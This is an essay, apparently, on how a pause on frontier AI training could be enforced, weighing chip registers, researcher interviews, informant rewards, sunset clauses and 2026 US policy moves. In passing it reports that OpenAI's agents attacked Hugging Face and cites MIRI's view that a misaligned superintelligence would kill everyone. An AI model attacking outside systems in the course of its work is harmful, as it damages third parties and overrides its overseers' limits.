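Hendrycks says a pause need not cover small groups. At the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, by Constantin's account, he called for an indefinite pause on only the biggest training runs. Companies could still sell access to finished models and train narrow ones, such as voice models or DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. During the pause, engineers could make existing models more reliable and secure and help protect critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrower technical rules, but that the companies had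 blocked them for years.

This pause would not at first need the surveillance state that Hodak said enforcement would take. A training run as large as today's biggest takes tens of thousands of chips and tens of megawatts of power, and inspectors can look for those without knowing any researcher's name. The exceptions would complicate enforcement, because a company might train a general model and call it a biology model, but auditors inside the company could check.

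Hendrycks is probably right about 2027, but Hodak's objection becomes stronger the longer the pause lasts, and it may hold in 2037. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in about seven years 16 chips will be enough to match the capability of today's largest training run. The government would then have to lower its limit until it covered small groups, or accept that they could do what it had forbidden large companies to do.

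### Whether inspecting facilities would be enough

The IAEA inspects reactors, enrichment plants and uranium stocks, but it does not monitor most physicists. In 2026, participants in an online thread with Adam Scholl debated whether similarly light controls could hold back AI. One view was that bans on AI data centres or powerful chips might seriously slow progress. One participant thought such controls could last for decades and suggested requiring all AI chips costing more than about $1,000 to run only approved code. Phones and game consoles already block unapproved programs, and their owners hardly notice.

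This participant was about 85% confident that ending large-scale industrial investment would be enough. Training on a laptop becomes possible only after decades of further progress in chips and algorithms, so a government that stopped the investment early would never have to search laptops. Social stigma would help by steering talented people into other careers, as it does with nuclear weapons.

Others in the thread doubted the comparison. Few people want to design a better warhead in their spare time, but many would want to work on AI if companies no longer could. A theorist might also find a far more efficient approach without any large experiments. Nuclear controls leave basic research largely free. Physicists have studied the use of lasers to enrich uranium since the 1970s, and they publish work on new kinds of laser without scrutiny. Nobody has yet found a way to enrich uranium cheaply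 in a basement, but that may be due more to physics than to the controls.

Governments can limit nuclear weapons by restricting uranium. Chips play the same role in AI and come from even fewer suppliers, which is the best reason to take the comparison seriously. But approving code is more intrusive than counting uranium. An official would have to either read each program before it runs or approve a developer once and trust whatever that developer writes. Reading each program would expose researchers' unpublished work and put every university laboratory with a modern chip under review. Approving developers only once would miss dishonest ones.

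Whether light controls would be enough depends on whether the next large advance needs industrial resources. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest gains appear only at large scale, which supports the participant who trusts light controls. But many innovations began on eight chips or fewer, and this supports the participants who doubt such controls would work.

### Whether voters would let it go that far

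Some defenders of a pause accept that enforcing it might eventually require watching everyone, but they expect voters to end it long before then. A government that made its citizens wear cameras would presumably lose the next election. If so, a pause that could not be enforced without such surveillance would probably lapse before it led to a police state.

The reply is persuasive about freedom tags but less so about enforcement that expands in small steps. An agency might start with chip records, add interviews after its first failure, and add rewards for informants after its second. Each step would look modest compared with the one before. Matthew Barnett gives the example of Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which the government announced as a three-month measure and then turned into a permanent phase-out. He expects an AI pause to be extended in the same way, because nobody knows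 how to prove that a new system is safe. He put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10% to 50%.

A long ban doesn't have to be oppressive, however. Democracies have kept two of his own examples of lasting moratoriums, on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests, without becoming police states. But cloning has few customers, and other countries can detect a nuclear explosion. Advanced AI could make a country enormously rich, so the temptation to cheat would be much greater. He compares the problem to tax havens, which persist although most governments would like to close them.

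### Countries outside the agreement

Belrose doubts that every country would join, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, argues that a coalition can work without some countries if its members own most of the world's AI chips and control chip production. The coalition would have to include the United States and China, along with suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Members would deny outsiders new chips, chipmaking machines and cloud access, so a country that stayed out would be left with ageing hardware.

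Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help paying for monitoring. Those that stayed out would face trade restrictions and import bans on their AI services. If any country moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to help neutralise its large chip clusters over 12 months, though a government determined to build superintelligence might ignore that duty.

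Even this approach restricts some people directly. The draft's ban on assisting prohibited research would apply to citizens of member states anywhere in the world, and those states would discourage specialists from travelling to rogue states. Paid jobs in safer research would make former AI developers more expensive for a secret project to hire.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team offers North Korea and Iran as precedents for pressure on countries that break a norm, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has survived that failure so far. MIRI holds that a single misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so a coalition as successful as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might not be enough. The team's best answer is that an outsider with few chips would need many years of research to make up for the shortage. It concedes that the coalition's task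 gets harder the longer governments wait.

### Three packages of powers

The least burdensome package covers only chips and companies. It includes a chip register, a limit on training runs, reports from cloud providers, auditors inside declared companies and legal protection for whistleblowers. A known company would find it hard to cheat, because its chips, its supplier's records and its engineers could all expose the violation. A secret state project would be harder to catch, though other governments could stop it from buying new chips and might notice a large site. A small group with one server would almost certainly go unnoticed.

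A government could also monitor known researchers through yearly interviews, employment checks and registration of sensitive projects. Interviewing the 5,000 or so technical staff of the top AI companies would take only a few dozen inspectors. The checks might expose a state project recruiting specialists, or a company that had moved a team into an unregistered subsidiary. They would expose a small group only if its members were already being monitored. Thousands of people who had done nothing wrong would have to account for themselves every year, and the China Initiative showed how badly scientists can react to that kind of scrutiny.

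The main benefit of monitoring researchers may be extra time. If a research ban halved the pace of improvement, a 16-chip limit would last nearly 14 years instead of seven. But auditors inside the companies could stop the best-funded research without monitoring researchers' private lives, so interviews would account for only part of the extra time.

The broadest package adds a general duty to report violations, or rewards for reporting them. It is the only package with much chance of finding small groups. Suppose there are 20 such groups, ten people know about each, and each of those people has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. About two groups a year would be reported. If a reward raised each person's chance of reporting to 5%, the number would rise to about eight.

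The same reward would be available to everyone else in the field. If it led to one more mistaken report for every 100 of 50,000 lawful researchers, there would be 500 extra mistaken reports to uncover six extra groups. That might be justified if each group could cause a catastrophe, but it would be far too many if most of them were graduate students with a slightly faster training method. East Germany's experience also suggests that the distrust created by informing would outlast the pause.

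| | Chips and companies | Plus known researchers | Plus general informing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret state project | Sometimes caught | Slightly more often | Little change unless insiders can flee |
| Known company | Usually caught | Slightly more often | Little change |
| Small independent group | Rarely caught | Caught only if members are on the list | Sometimes caught |
| Main cost | Business secrets | Privacy and fear among thousands of researchers | Mistaken reports and lasting distrust |
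| How long it holds | About 3 to 11 years | Longer if it slows research | Until projects need very few people |

The estimate ranges from three to eleven years because compute needs might fall at different rates, and it applies to a training run the size of today's largest. AI could make all three packages stop working sooner. Once models do most of the research, a list of specialists is less useful, and the only person able to inform on a project may be the one running it.

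A legislature could pass the chip package without testing many constitutional limits. General informing would raise the most legal problems, over vague offences and self-incrimination, and would be the hardest to defend to voters.

### Open and closed states

Whistleblowers help every package of enforcement measures, but they can speak much more safely in some countries than in others. An engineer in California who reports a banned training run can hire a lawyer, talk to a newspaper and sue if the company fires her, while an engineer in a closed state may endanger her family by visiting a forbidden website.

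Suppose an open country and a closed one each run a secret project that 100 people know about for five years. If each person in the open country has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that someone reports it is over 99%. If each person in the closed country has a 0.01% chance, it is about 5%. If both countries had signed the same agreement, only the closed one could realistically break it in secret.

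The open country's leaders would know this before they signed, and they would learn little from the silence of their rival's scientists. They would therefore want checks that work equally well in both countries, such as chip counts, satellite images and measurements of power use. Private interviews with foreign inspectors and offers of asylum would help insiders in the closed state speak more freely, though that state could still choose who attends the interviews and keep their families at home.

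The gap is probably smaller for military projects. A democracy would classify such a project and could prosecute anyone who exposed it, as Israel did with Vanunu. But unlike a closed state, it would still have a free press and an opposition party with reasons to ask questions.

A closed state could find a small group of rogue researchers more easily than a democracy could, because it already reads messages and tracks travel. But it would have more trouble than a democracy would in convincing anyone that its own government was complying with the pause.

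### Expiry dates, outside review and narrow offences

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, had such clauses for 16 of its surveillance provisions. In 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent and kept expiry dates on the other two, which lapsed in 2020. The NSA had used one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Legislators sometimes take powers back, but Congress kept most of these and let the others expire only after more than 18 years.

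Independent review helped to end the bulk collection. Judges on a secret court had repeatedly approved the programme since 2006. After the Snowden disclosures, a federal watchdog called the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined it with access to classified files. In 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress stopped the bulk collection the following year. But a president can weaken the reviewers. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

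A ban on AI research would need separate expiry dates for its powers. Limits on large training runs shouldn't end overnight. Belrose calculated that if chips kept improving at their usual rate, they would provide 16 times as much computing power for the same money after a ten-year pause, so developers could train far more powerful models on the day it ended. Legislators could instead raise the limit gradually. Powers over people, such as the power to interview them, could expire much sooner, perhaps after two years, because ending interviews creates no immediate danger.

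Before each renewal, the enforcement agency could publish how many people it had questioned and how many violations it had found that chip records had missed. If 10,000 interviews had turned up no such violations, legislators would have good reason to let the power lapse. The agency would reply that the interviews had deterred violators, which would be hard to disprove. An outside board with full access could at least check whether the agency had any evidence for this.

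Narrow offences limit what an agency can do while its powers last. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the American government be able to block a model's release after outside testing. It could block a release only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

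The government used broader powers that month. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials didn't need an informant because they already knew which company to order. The episode is good evidence that a democratic government can stop a known company from offering a model, but it gives little reason to expect that the government would use a general power carefully. Lawfare describes a licensing system that developed in practice under an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

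### Pausing and pacing in 2026

American politics moved towards slower AI development in 2026, but hardly at all towards policing researchers. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models, and that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". In July, AI company employees used the Pacing the Frontier letter to request tools for slowing development.

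In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought the idea had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then having companies in democracies agree on limits, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Training would continue, but he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

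*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to have governments set the pace, and to choose auditors whom the companies can't dismiss. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown and attacked Anthropic because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

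The White House nevertheless adopted part of the plan. Its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed on 29 September, recommended steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. In December, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The package of controls on chips and companies would need such auditors, but also limits on training and penalties for breaking them, whereas the Accord is voluntary.

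In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Auditors could enforce the speed limit only by examining a company's internal research, so the law would require some of the same access as a research ban. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) agreed with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter rules.

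But Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would seek cooperation with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips. The MIRI draft needs China as a founding member, and China would be hard to recruit while those restrictions remained.

Voters seem more willing to slow AI than the president is. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only about half thought it very important that the government promote innovation.

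Support for an outright halt is less clear. CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 82% of 1,007 likely voters said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. That condition could amount to a long pause, but the institute campaigns for AI rules, and people may agree to such a statement without thinking about its drawbacks.

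Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February and found that they preferred rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Pollsters don't appear to have asked whether voters would prefer rules even if they lost some privacy. Someone who would accept a weaker position against China might still object to inspectors reading her code, or to a law that required her to report a colleague. Hendrycks told the DealBook audience that the midterm elections had given politicians room to discuss a pause openly, but candidates who propose one still have no good evidence about how much enforcement voters would accept.
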